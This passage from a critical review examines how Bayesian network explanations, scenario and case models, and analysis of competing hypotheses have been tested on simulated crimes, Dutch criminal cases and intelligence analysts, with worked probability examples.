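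The scores are approximate, and Sevilla and colleagues call the formula behind them purely heuristic. They compared the resulting probabilities with those from a standard algorithm in seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, but the average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. The method is therefore better at finding the important arguments than at measuring their strength, and an error of 0.1 could matter a great deal in a criminal case.

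The program's wording also needs care, because it uses "strongly" for any change in the log-odds from 1 up to 10. If the logarithms are natural, that range covers changes in the odds by a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. A factor of 3 would count as weak on the scale in Vlek's report.

### Do explanations help people?

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people the same homicide network with four kinds of explanation, including Timmer's arguments and Vlek's scenarios. Twelve people drew a conclusion from the scenarios without expressing doubts, more than for any other explanation. People often talked about scenarios when discussing the other methods too, and several found the label "infinite" in Timmer's diagram confusing. However, the network came from Vlek's own work and suited her method. The researchers also recorded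 only whether people felt they understood, and did not check whether their conclusions were correct. Eleven of the 20 thought the plain network gave the most insight, while four chose the scenarios.

Two user studies have tested the factor arguments. In the first, Sevilla and colleagues found that users considered them significantly more useful than an existing method. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín report that these users were 25 people with backgrounds in computer science and engineering. Babakov and colleagues ran the second study with 124 members of the public. Most of the 88 people in the final analysis said that the explanations helped them and increased their trust. However, everyone saw the prediction first without an explanation and then with one, and answered different questions each time, so the ratings can't be used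 to measure how much difference the explanation made. The analysis also left out people who did badly on an introductory quiz. Some participants noticed that the wording didn't match the numbers. In one example, the text described a path as "weakly" raising the probability of severe damage to a car, while the display showed the total rising from 12.8% to 55.3%.

The best evidence comes from *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025), because it used a control group and questions with correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to receive verbal explanations, visual ones, both or neither. All three kinds of explanation helped people say how much a finding mattered, which paths it worked through, and how it interacted with other findings. The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks on one-mark questions.

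People showed no detectable gain on questions that required them to combine the information about paths with a further inference of their own. The other questions were easier to answer directly from the explanation, as Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge for the verbal version. The result shows that people can find and read the relevant information, but not that they can use it to assess an unfamiliar case. The networks were also small, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

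### Arrows and causes

In the quiz that Babakov and colleagues used, 102 people correctly answered that smoking directly causes lung cancer in the network shown, while seven reversed the relationship. Another question asked whether an abnormal X-ray could affect the probabilities of other variables. Fifteen people thought it could not, because no arrow led out of the X-ray, but evidence about an effect also changes the probability of its causes.

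The first question treats an arrow as a cause, which is right for that network but not for every network. In the five-node criminal case, an analyst could reverse the arrow between the motive and the psychologist's report. The report would then have a probability of 0.125, and the motive would have a probability of 0.24 given the report and about 0.023 without it. Every combination of values would have the same probability as before, but anyone who read the arrow causally would wrongly conclude that the report caused the suspect's motive.

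Timmer and colleagues prove that networks that differ only in such reversals have the same support graph, so their method removes this source of confusion. The program from Sevilla and colleagues can reintroduce it, because it uses "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one. With the arrow reversed, it would describe the report as causing the motive. In *Constructing and Understanding Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Scenario Schemes*, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues avoid this by having the modeller label each arrow within a scenario as causal or temporal. These labels appear in the text as "therefore" and "then". The causal claims come from the modeller, and a critic can dispute them.

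Even when every arrow is causal, a reader can mistake the strength of a piece of evidence for the size of a causal effect. In an invented example from Nyberg and colleagues, learning that someone used a certain sunscreen raises the probability of a skin condition by 28 percentage points. Most people who use the sunscreen have been to a particular beach, and the beach can cause the condition. This connection through the beach adds 32 points, while the sunscreen itself lowers the probability by 4. Someone who thought the sunscreen caused the 28-point increase would stop using a product that gives slight protection.

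## How do the methods perform when tested?

A reader can understand a network perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the network is wrong. Such mistakes are hard to find using real murders, since the truth about a disputed killing seldom comes out. They are easier to find using a computer simulation, where researchers can look up what happened.

### Simulated thefts

*Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2023) tests Vlek's method on simulated encounters between two pedestrians on Groningen's central square. An old person carries a valuable object, and a young person steals it if it seems valuable enough, its owner seems vulnerable enough and the thief gets close. The old person also has a 1 in 500 chance of dropping the object at each step. Each run results in a theft, an accidental loss or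 neither.

The task was to work out which of these had happened, using four pieces of evidence: a psychologist's report that the young person is capable of the theft, camera footage of the two people together, footage of the theft itself, and the absence of the object. Each can be true or false, which makes 16 combinations, but six cannot occur. For example, a camera can't film the theft without filming the two people.

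The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times and built four networks. Two had the structure that Vlek's method prescribes, with scenario nodes and a constraint node. For the other two, a learning algorithm chose the structure from the recorded runs. One network of each kind used probabilities taken straight from the simulation, and the other rounded them to 0, 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.99 or 1, to imitate an expert who can't make fine distinctions.

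For each combination of evidence, they compared the network's probabilities for the three scenarios (P) with how often each scenario really occurred (F):

error = √[(F₁ − P₁)² + (F₂ − P₂)² + (F₃ − P₃)²]

| Structure | Probabilities | Average error, 10 possible combinations | Average error, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlek's method | Exact | 0.025 | 0.141 |
| Vlek's method | Rounded | 0.074 | 0.046 |
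| Learned | Exact | 0.021 | 0.137 |
| Learned | Rounded | 0.026 | 0.140 |

With exact probabilities, Vlek's structure was almost as accurate as the learned one over the combinations that can occur. Rounding the probabilities tripled the error of Vlek's structure but hardly affected the learned network. This may be because Vlek's structure has 14 arrows and the learned one has 8, so it had more probabilities to round.

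The rounded version of Vlek's network scored best over all 16 combinations of evidence, but only because it handled the six impossible combinations better. A network should return no answer for these. The other three networks each gave a confident answer for two of the six, and each mistake added about 0.06 to a network's average error. In Vlek's network, rounding happened to change a probability of 0.0004 to 0, which made the network reject both combinations. This advantage is of little use to a detective, but van Leeuwen and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that modellers should ask which pieces of evidence exclude each other.

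The averages also give every combination the same weight, although thefts are rare in the simulation. Under the simulation's settings, the object has a 0.1 probability of being valuable enough and the owner has a 0.5 probability of being old enough, so a young person who sees the owner has a motive only about 5% of the time. A network could therefore do badly on the most common evidence and still have a good average.

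Even a perfect network could not have settled some cases without more evidence. When the psychologist's report was positive and the object was gone, but no camera had filmed a theft, the young person was guilty in about 90% of runs. In the rest, the old person had dropped the object.

The simulation was a good test of the structure, but a much weaker test of what happens when people use the method. It supplied all the probabilities, including the priors of whole scenarios, which somebody has to guess in a murder case. The psychologist's report was also never positive unless the young person had a motive, which is unrealistic. And the networks listed every outcome the simulation could produce.

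### When the true story is missing

Real investigators can't list everything that might have happened. In *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026) therefore compared four ways of building a network, with and without a complete list of scenarios. They again used a simulated crime and judged the networks on five measures of accuracy and computing performance. The methods did well when the list was complete, but some gave probabilities that differed from the true frequencies when it was incomplete. The method that models a scenario as a conjunction of events did well in both settings.

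An invented example shows how the distortion can arise. Suppose that 1,000 runs include 30 thefts, 10 accidental drops and 60 cases in which the old person leaves the object in a café, a possibility nobody has thought of. The object is missing in 100 runs, so if all we know is that it is missing, the probability of theft is 30%. A network with a constraint node that requires either a theft or a drop leaves out the café. It divides all the probability between the two listed scenarios, so the probability of theft becomes 30/40, or 75%. The odds of theft against a drop are still correct, at 3 to 1, but the probability of theft is far too high.

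The network can also represent runs with neither a theft nor a drop if the theft scenario is true exactly when its events happen and nothing forces one of the listed scenarios to be true. The object is missing in 60 of these 960 runs, so the probability for this case in the table for "the object is missing" should be 60/960, or 0.0625. With this entry, the network gives the correct answer of 30%.

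But the network needs the 0.0625 as an input. A simulation can provide it by counting every missing object, whatever the cause. An analyst who has never thought of the café might well enter 0, and the network would then give 75% again. Allowing for an unknown story helps only if the analyst also makes a reasonable guess at how well unknown stories would explain the evidence.

### Two analysts and a robbery

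Parties have presented Bayesian models of whole cases in three Dutch trials, and each time the court declined to use them. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen looked at a more modest use, checking a verdict the court has already reached. An outside expert chose a case that neither researcher knew, and each independently built a network of it, first as a graph without numbers and then with probabilities.

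The case was the armed robbery of a supermarket in Nieuw-Dordrecht in March 2021. A man with his face covered threatened the cashiers, took the cash and ran to his car. The defendant's phone had connected to the network near the scene, his car resembled the one on the security footage, and he walked and moved like the robber. A woman in the shop first recognised the robber's accent. After hearing who the suspect was, she recognised him as her former partner. But one witness described a neck tattoo that the defendant doesn't have, and the witnesses remembered a silver gun while his was gold. The court convicted him, although it thought many of the pieces of evidence proved little individually.

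| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Idioms for parts of a case | A scenario |
| Nodes without and with numbers | 23 and 24 | 52 and 52 |
| Arrows without and with numbers | 29 and 25 | 57 and 56 |
| Total time | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours |

The difference in size was partly due to the first analyst using a free version of the software, which limits the size of a network, and leaving out some of the evidence to fit. The second analyst's total stayed at 52 nodes, but 18 of them differed between the two versions, often only in wording.

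Adding numbers made both analysts rethink the graph. While filling in the table for whether the robber had used the defendant's gun, the first analyst realised that the graph needed a separate node for whether the robber's gun was gold. Both also reworded about a quarter of their variables, because labels such as "CCTV" were too vague to assign a probability to. This casts doubt on the proposal that judges could use a graph without numbers as a quick check, since the analysts found many of the problems by adding numbers.

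Neither analyst found a probabilistic fallacy in the verdict, but both found steps that the court didn't justify. The first noticed that the court had no figures for how common such a gun was. The second noticed that the court assumed that the man in the shop and the man near the car were the same person. Di Bello thinks networks handle this kind of step badly. After talking to legal professionals, Hampson and van Leeuwen doubted that judges could spare the 5.5 hours that the second analyst needed just to read the case and draw the graph.

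The study compared the graphs, not the resulting probabilities of guilt, so it doesn't show whether two careful analysts would agree on how likely the defendant was to be guilty.

### Three checks on one network

The two analysts then built a joint network with 51 nodes, 23 of them for evidence, 13 for hypotheses and 15 for the reliability of the evidence. They agreed on the probabilities. In 2026, van Leeuwen and Hampson checked whether the network as a whole behaved as they expected.

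They first calculated the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence by itself. These are some of the results, with numbers above 1 favouring guilt:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Phone signal at the defendant's work | 0.23 |
| A witness reports a neck tattoo | 0.96 |
| Evidence about the gun, six nodes combined | 1 |
| Make of the car | 7 |
| Specific features of the car | 12 |
| A second witness's testimony about the car | 14 |
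| Phone signal near the scene | 14 |
| Gait | 90 |
| The former partner recognises him | 141 |

The gun evidence had a ratio of 1, meaning it had no effect. That could be right if the resemblance between the guns and the difference in colour cancelled out, but both modellers had been unsure how to represent this evidence and took the result as a sign that they had got it wrong. The tattoo should have counted strongly for the defence, since the defendant can't be the robber if the witness is right. The strongest item in the network was a recognition that the witness made only after learning who the suspect was.

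In the second check, the evidence was entered in roughly the order it came up in the case. The probability of guilt started at 0.0001, a rough estimate based on the number of gun-owning men in the area. It was still below 0.01 after the first testimony, then rose to 0.32 with the gait evidence. The rest of the prosecution's evidence raised it to 0.94, the defence's evidence lowered it to 0.78, and the former partner's recognition raised it to 0.998.

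So the final figure depends heavily on her recognition, the item that the modellers trusted least. Without it, the probability is 78%, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. Multiplying these odds by its likelihood ratio of 141 gives about 500 to 1, or 99.8%. A ratio of 10 would give 97%.

This check also showed how the items overlap. The make of the car raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.87. Adding the car's specific features and the second witness's testimony about it, which have likelihood ratios of 12 and 14 when taken separately, raised the probability only to 0.89. If these two items had been independent of the first and of each other, they would have multiplied the odds by 168, but in the network they multiplied them by about 1.2. Whichever item about the car was added first had most of the effect, so multiplying the likelihood ratios in the table would greatly overstate the strength of the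 evidence.

For the third check, the modellers left out the gun and calculated the probability of guilt for all 65,536 combinations of the other 16 items. The number of items favouring the prosecution was a poor guide to this probability. It could be as low as 0.2 with 13 favourable items, yet two sets of only six favourable items kept it at 0.5 or above whatever the other ten showed. Both sets contained the gait and the former partner's recognition, and neither contained anything about the car. The probability of guilt would therefore stay at 0.5 or above even if the defendant's car didn't match and a witness had seen a tattoo that nobody disputed. The modellers thought this was wrong and decided that the evidence about the car and the tattoo needed more weight.

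Van Leeuwen and Hampson trusted their intuition over the network in each of these conflicts, though they accept that their intuition may sometimes have been wrong. Their choice seems right for the gun, but people's intuitions about combined evidence are often poor, which is a main reason for using a network. The checks are good at finding where a network and its makers disagree, but someone still has to work out which is mistaken. A network that passes all three checks could still be wrong about the robbery.

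### Five analyses of the Simonshaven killing

Prakken, Bex and Mackor edited a journal issue in which separate teams analysed the killing of Jenny Lourens using arguments, scenarios, the hybrid theory, a Bayesian network and case models. The police found her husband Ed shaking and spattered with blood. He had a small wound on his forehead, while her injuries were extreme. The couple had separated a few months earlier, and he had threatened and attacked her before. He blamed a robber, but nothing valuable was missing, and he had waited 40 minutes before calling for help. In his favour, a cartridge carried the DNA of an unknown person.

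Two courts convicted the defendant, and the case model gives the same result. With all the evidence included, his guilt is conclusive and has a probability of 100%. Verheij considers the appeal court's decision balanced and differs from it only in treating the denial by the alternative suspect, Perry Sultan, as neutral. However, Verheij took the model's exclusions from the court's decision, so the agreement was guaranteed.

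The Bayesian network's results differed to some extent from the courts' conclusions. In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) tried some assumptions that would seem reasonable to the prosecution and others that would seem reasonable to the defence. The probability of guilt was usually fairly high, but generally below 95%, a common figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt. This doesn't show that the courts were wrong because, as the team states, both the graph and the probabilities had to come from subjective judgements. In a commentary, the mathematician Ronald Meester concentrated on why the numbers didn't work. Hampson and van Leeuwen add that the team explains little about what the individual variables mean, which makes the network hard to interpret even for specialists.

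The other approaches bring out different parts of the case. The defence argued that Lourens, who had heart problems and emphysema, was too ill to have used so much force. His son replied that he was capable enough when he took his medication, and an expert also thought him strong enough. An argument diagram can represent this exchange as an objection and two replies, but it doesn't show how much doubt remains. Comparing scenarios draws attention to how odd the defence's story is, since in it a robber beats one person to death, barely hurts the other and leaves the valuables behind.

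| Approach | What the analyst has to supply | What the result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Generalisations and objections | How much doubt a partly answered objection leaves |
| Scenarios | Rival stories and a judgement of which is better | How much better it is |
| Hybrid theory | Stories, arguments and commonsense assumptions | Differences in strength between items that count equally |
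| Bayesian network | A graph and all its probabilities | What the variables mean and how uncertain the numbers are |
| Case model | A list of cases and their order | Combinations that nobody listed |

Most lawyers would call the robbery story implausible, but Di Bello has objected that theories of this kind leave "plausibility" undefined. The hybrid theory defines it in terms of commonsense assumptions, and case models define it in terms of their ranking. Neither definition gives a reason to accept a particular assumption or ranking, so the objection still counts against using either approach in a real case.

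Giving a case model numbers also reveals a modelling choice that the ranking alone does not show. With Verheij's illustrative probabilities, guilt starts at 50%, Sultan and an unknown robber at 20% each, and some other explanation at 10%. Clearing Sultan raises guilt to 62.5% and the unknown robber to 25%. An analyst may doubt that clearing one suspect should make an unknown robber more probable, and Verheij says that anyone who rejects this effect should build the model differently.

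It is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from the methods. The teams chose different facts to model and described them differently, so a disagreement between the Bayesian network and the case model may reflect these choices.

### Two methods, one team

To remove that difficulty, van Leeuwen and Verheij built both a scenario network and a case model of the murder for which Pascal F. was convicted, using the same evidence in the same order. They chose a case with an undisputed outcome. In the network, Pascal's guilt and his story of kidnapping and amnesia each started at 50%. They took this way of representing the presumption of innocence from the Simonshaven network.

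| Evidence entered so far | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The body | 43% |
| Signs of violence | 76% |
| The weapon | 83% |
| The victim greets someone during a phone call, then screams | 83% |
| Pascal's testimony about kidnapping and amnesia | 64% |
| Bloodstains in the victim's car | 75% |
| Testimony about a conflict | 75% |
| No concrete evidence of a kidnapping | 96% |
| No medical sign of amnesia | 99% |
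| Pascal's phone call to his parents | Close to 100% |

The two models developed in similar ways as the evidence came in, but this is weak support for either, because the case model influenced the numbers that van Leeuwen and Verheij chose for the network. It also looks odd that neither the phone call nor the testimony about a conflict changes the probability of guilt. The call should matter, since the other tenants had already left for work and the greeting suggests that the victim met someone she knew, and the testimony supplies the motive. The same warning sign appeared with the gun in the robbery network.

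The largest late change comes from the lack of evidence for a kidnapping, which raises the odds of guilt from 3:1 to 24:1. Kidnapping with amnesia is the only alternative to guilt in the network, so anything that makes it less probable raises the probability of guilt. But an innocent man might also invent a kidnapping, for instance to hide where he had been. The case model includes the possibility that Pascal was neither guilty nor kidnapped, without indicating how probable it is, and rules it out only when the phone call to his parents is added. Just before that step, the network already gives guilt a probability of 99%.

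## Does analysis of competing hypotheses improve judgement?

Researchers have tried the methods for legal cases on only a handful of crimes. Intelligence agencies use a simpler method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which psychologists have tested on working analysts in randomised experiments. Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency developed ACH because he thought analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation, check that the evidence fits it, and stop. Much of that evidence usually fits the rival explanations too.

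Intelligence agencies adopted techniques like analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a 2004 law made them compulsory in US intelligence work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that the US government's handbook calls ACH highly effective but cites no evidence for this.

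### Eight steps

Heuer describes the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and any expected signs that are missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
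4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Decide in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

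Heuer thinks analysts are most likely to misunderstand step 3, because people naturally consider one hypothesis at a time. Working across a row shows an item's diagnosticity, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness the patient has. In Heuer's invented example, analysts in 1993 want to know whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement is useless, since he might say the same thing whatever he planned. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is more useful, because it is more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.

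Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would test soon. But if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to see any. A table with a column for the hypothesis that India was concealing a planned test would have made them ask how well India could hide the preparations.

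### Part Popper, part Bayes

Step 5 comes from falsification, the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Heuer argues that a long list of evidence consistent with a hypothesis proves little, since it may fit rival hypotheses equally well, whereas one inconsistent item can be enough to reject the hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues reply that Popper was concerned with universal claims. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but hardly any single report could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". Evidence against such a claim usually makes it less probable without ruling it out.

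Diagnosticity is closer to Bayesian reasoning. Heuer suggests that analysts can replace the marks in the table with numbers by asking how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. These numbers give the likelihood ratios, and in step 4 analysts can safely delete any item whose ratios are all 1.

However, ACH leaves out the rest of Bayes' theorem. None of its eight steps involves estimating how probable the hypotheses were before considering the evidence, and the analyst counts marks instead of multiplying likelihood ratios.

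### How counting can mislead

Suppose two items of evidence count slightly against H1 and a third counts strongly against H2:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H2 | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.8 | H1 |
| Second item | 0.8 | H1 |
| Third item | 20 | H2 |

H1 has two items against it and H2 has one, so counting them favours H2. But if the items are independent given each hypothesis, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 in favour of H1.

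Heuer knew that some items matter more than others and called the count a rough ranking. He wanted analysts to reconsider it, and to overrule the table if it left out something important. Later versions of ACH use a scale from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent", and add up only the negative scores. In the example, the hypotheses still tie, because H1 gets −1 twice and H2 gets −2 once. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying ratios becomes adding, the third item should weigh about 13 times as much as either of the others.

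Leaving out the positive scores loses information as well. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items of evidence, while B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B higher because its negative score is smaller. But suppose the scores from 2 down to −2 stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the evidence. All five items together then have a probability of about 0.066 under A and 0.026 under B, which favours A by 2.5 to 1.

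The total also depends on how readily an analyst uses −2. Three analysts might agree that five items count mildly against A and three count somewhat more strongly against B. Each analyst gives A a total of −5. The first scores all three items against B as −2, for a total of −6, and favours A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, so A and B tie. The third uses −1 for all three, for a total of −3, and favours B. Mandel and colleagues, who devised this example, accidentally swap the first and third verdicts, but they are right that analysts who agree about the evidence can reach three different conclusions.

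### An explosion on a battleship

These faults would matter less if ACH still made people less biased. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, here the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. They published the study again in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for an explosion in a gun turret of the USS Iowa in 1989: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Twelve learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a table as they read, while the other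 twelve filled in the table only at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they rated the next round of evidence as supporting it.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| With experience as analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Without such experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, so ACH appeared to help novices but not the people it was meant for. Even the result for novices is weak evidence, because it compares seven people with five, and the significance test treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people.

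The researchers had also arranged the evidence so that the least of it counted against the friction explanation. By the rule in step 5, that explanation should have received the most points. Both groups instead gave the most points to the ramming explanation, although participants may have disagreed with the researchers about what the evidence meant.

Martha Whitesmith ran another experiment in 2016, using a disguised version of a real intelligence case. It tested for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which the order of the information affects the judgement. ACH reduced neither, according to Karvetski and Mandel's summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). The experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

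### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Neither study had a correct answer to measure accuracy against. Mandel and colleagues therefore invented a problem that had one, and gave it to 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it on the problem. The others could work however they liked, and took the course afterwards.

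The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, later went through the same analysts' written work. These are the main results from both papers:

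| Measure | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
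| Analysts who picked the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was much better at telling which evidence was useful. The difference was 1.59 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. But within the ACH group, this skill had almost no relation to accuracy. Among the analysts without a technique, those who judged usefulness better also made smaller errors.

The untrained group did better on average error and on the sum of the probabilities, by 0.43 and 0.45 standard deviations. With 25 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.13). Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make judgement worse. Their data give some reason to suspect this, but they are much better evidence that the course did not greatly improve accuracy.

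The population shares help explain why knowing the useful evidence didn't lead to the right answer. Someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the shares would put Acanda first, at 36%, and Conda second, at 33%. Acanda is the least likely tribe, because only 5% of the population belongs to it. Ignoring the shares would have harmed ACH's results less if the tribes had been equally large.

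Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the information and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 0.14, smaller than either group's. Differences between methods are hard to detect when almost everyone finds the task this difficult.

The written work also shows that few analysts in the ACH group followed their training. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The experiment was therefore a weak test of Heuer's counting rule, but it did test what happens when an agency teaches ACH and tells people to use it, which is what an agency needs to know.

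### Gang members and street artists

Analysts rarely get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence in an online experiment with 227 Canadian graduates. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, based on a background check and two informants. The evidence came with ratings like those in intelligence reports, such as "likely" or "completely reliable". Participants first said what probabilities they took these terms to mean, so the researchers could compare their later answers with those Bayes' theorem gave using the same numbers.

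For example, someone might take "likely" to mean 75%, trust one informant 55% and trust the other 95%. If the background check and the weaker informant point to a street artist and the stronger informant to a gang member, the odds of a street artist are

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19

or a probability of about 16%.

People's answers differed from these calculated probabilities by 0.31 on average, and ACH had no significant effect on this gap (0.13 standard deviations). Both groups changed their minds far too little. The calculated probabilities were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, while people's answers were only 13 points away after the researchers rescaled them to add up to 100%.

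The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair had the same structure but with the hypotheses swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers to both. The mismatch averaged 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without, a small difference of borderline significance. ACH users also gave weight to reports they considered no better than a coin toss, which shifted their scores about a third as much as reports they considered certain.

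Since the participants provided their own probabilities, the experiment could test whether their reasoning was consistent but not whether it was accurate. Karvetski and Mandel also summarise a related experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. After using it, people gave less coherent probabilities, and averages across several people were less accurate.

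### What defenders can say

Half a day is little training, and the Canadian participants had only a one-slide overview and instructions along the way. Heuer expected people with practice to absorb the technique into their ordinary thinking, but no experiment described here followed analysts long enough to see whether this happens. The former analysts in the battleship study had experience in analysis but not in ACH. But more training might not solve the problem. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The British defence ministry's manual departs from Heuer's method by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

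Software could do the arithmetic. Pirolli, Good and colleagues compared a computer tool for ACH with ACH on paper, so their experiment couldn't show whether either was better than using no technique.

Another reply is that intelligence work is very different from the problem of the four tribes, with its complete list of hypotheses and its truthful prisoner. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should work better on messier problems if it fails on a tidy one. That answer is convincing for weighing evidence, but less so for the other steps. Heuer stressed thinking of more hypotheses, including deception. Because the experiment supplied all four hypotheses and ruled out lies, it did not test this part of ACH, which might have helped with India's nuclear tests. The little evidence on this point isn't encouraging. Dhami and colleagues review experiments with 27 junior engineers,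 in which ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses than people using two other techniques.

*Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes using ACH in a similar way during cyberattacks, to identify and then look for evidence that would clearly disprove a hypothesis. This use depends less on the final count, since the table is only needed to guide the search.

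Heuer also valued the table as an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees can find the exact cell in dispute, which is difficult with a narrative report. This is useful even if ACH doesn't improve accuracy, but only if the table reflects the analyst's actual reasoning. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised table. All 16 of the untrained analysts whose work allowed a comparison reached a conclusion that matched their notes. A reviewer who relied on those nine tables would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers.

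Intelligence professionals often tell critics that they have to do something, and that a structured technique at least does no harm. The experiments haven't firmly established that ACH does harm, but it takes up analysts' time, and agencies could try other things.

### Repairing the numbers afterwards

One option is to correct analysts' answers instead of changing how they work. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each of the 50 analysts' probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 1. For an analyst who answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, this means subtracting five percentage points from each. The average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, and averaging in groups of three achieved most of that further gain.

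These improvements are less impressive than they look. Averaging randomly generated answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. Using the tribes' population shares as the answers would also have given an error of about 0.09, without using any of the 12 characteristics. The one real sign of pooled knowledge was that averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which didn't happen with the random answers.

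### ACH with probabilities

Other researchers keep the table but change its entries or how the analyst combines them. The simplest Bayesian network for this has one node for the hypotheses, with an arrow to each item of evidence. Each cell of the table holds the probability of an item of evidence given a hypothesis, as in Heuer's optional version of step 3, and the hypotheses also get prior probabilities. Unlike the networks built from crime scenarios, this one doesn't need to represent the events in a story.

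The analyst can add arrows between items that depend on each other. ACH has no way to represent this dependence, and Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that its users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. If the two weak items in the counting example were the same report received twice, the correct ratio would be 0.8 × 20 = 16 to 1 for H1, but an analyst using ACH would still count two marks against H1.

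Pope and Jøsang based their version on subjective logic, which a company called Veriluma has used in its intelligence software, according to an online guide to ACH. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. To get a single probability, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 50%, an opinion of 0.45 belief, 0.45 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty gives a probability of 50%, and so does complete uncertainty. Analysts can distinguish balanced evidence from ignorance by looking at all three numbers, but they have more numbers to estimate.

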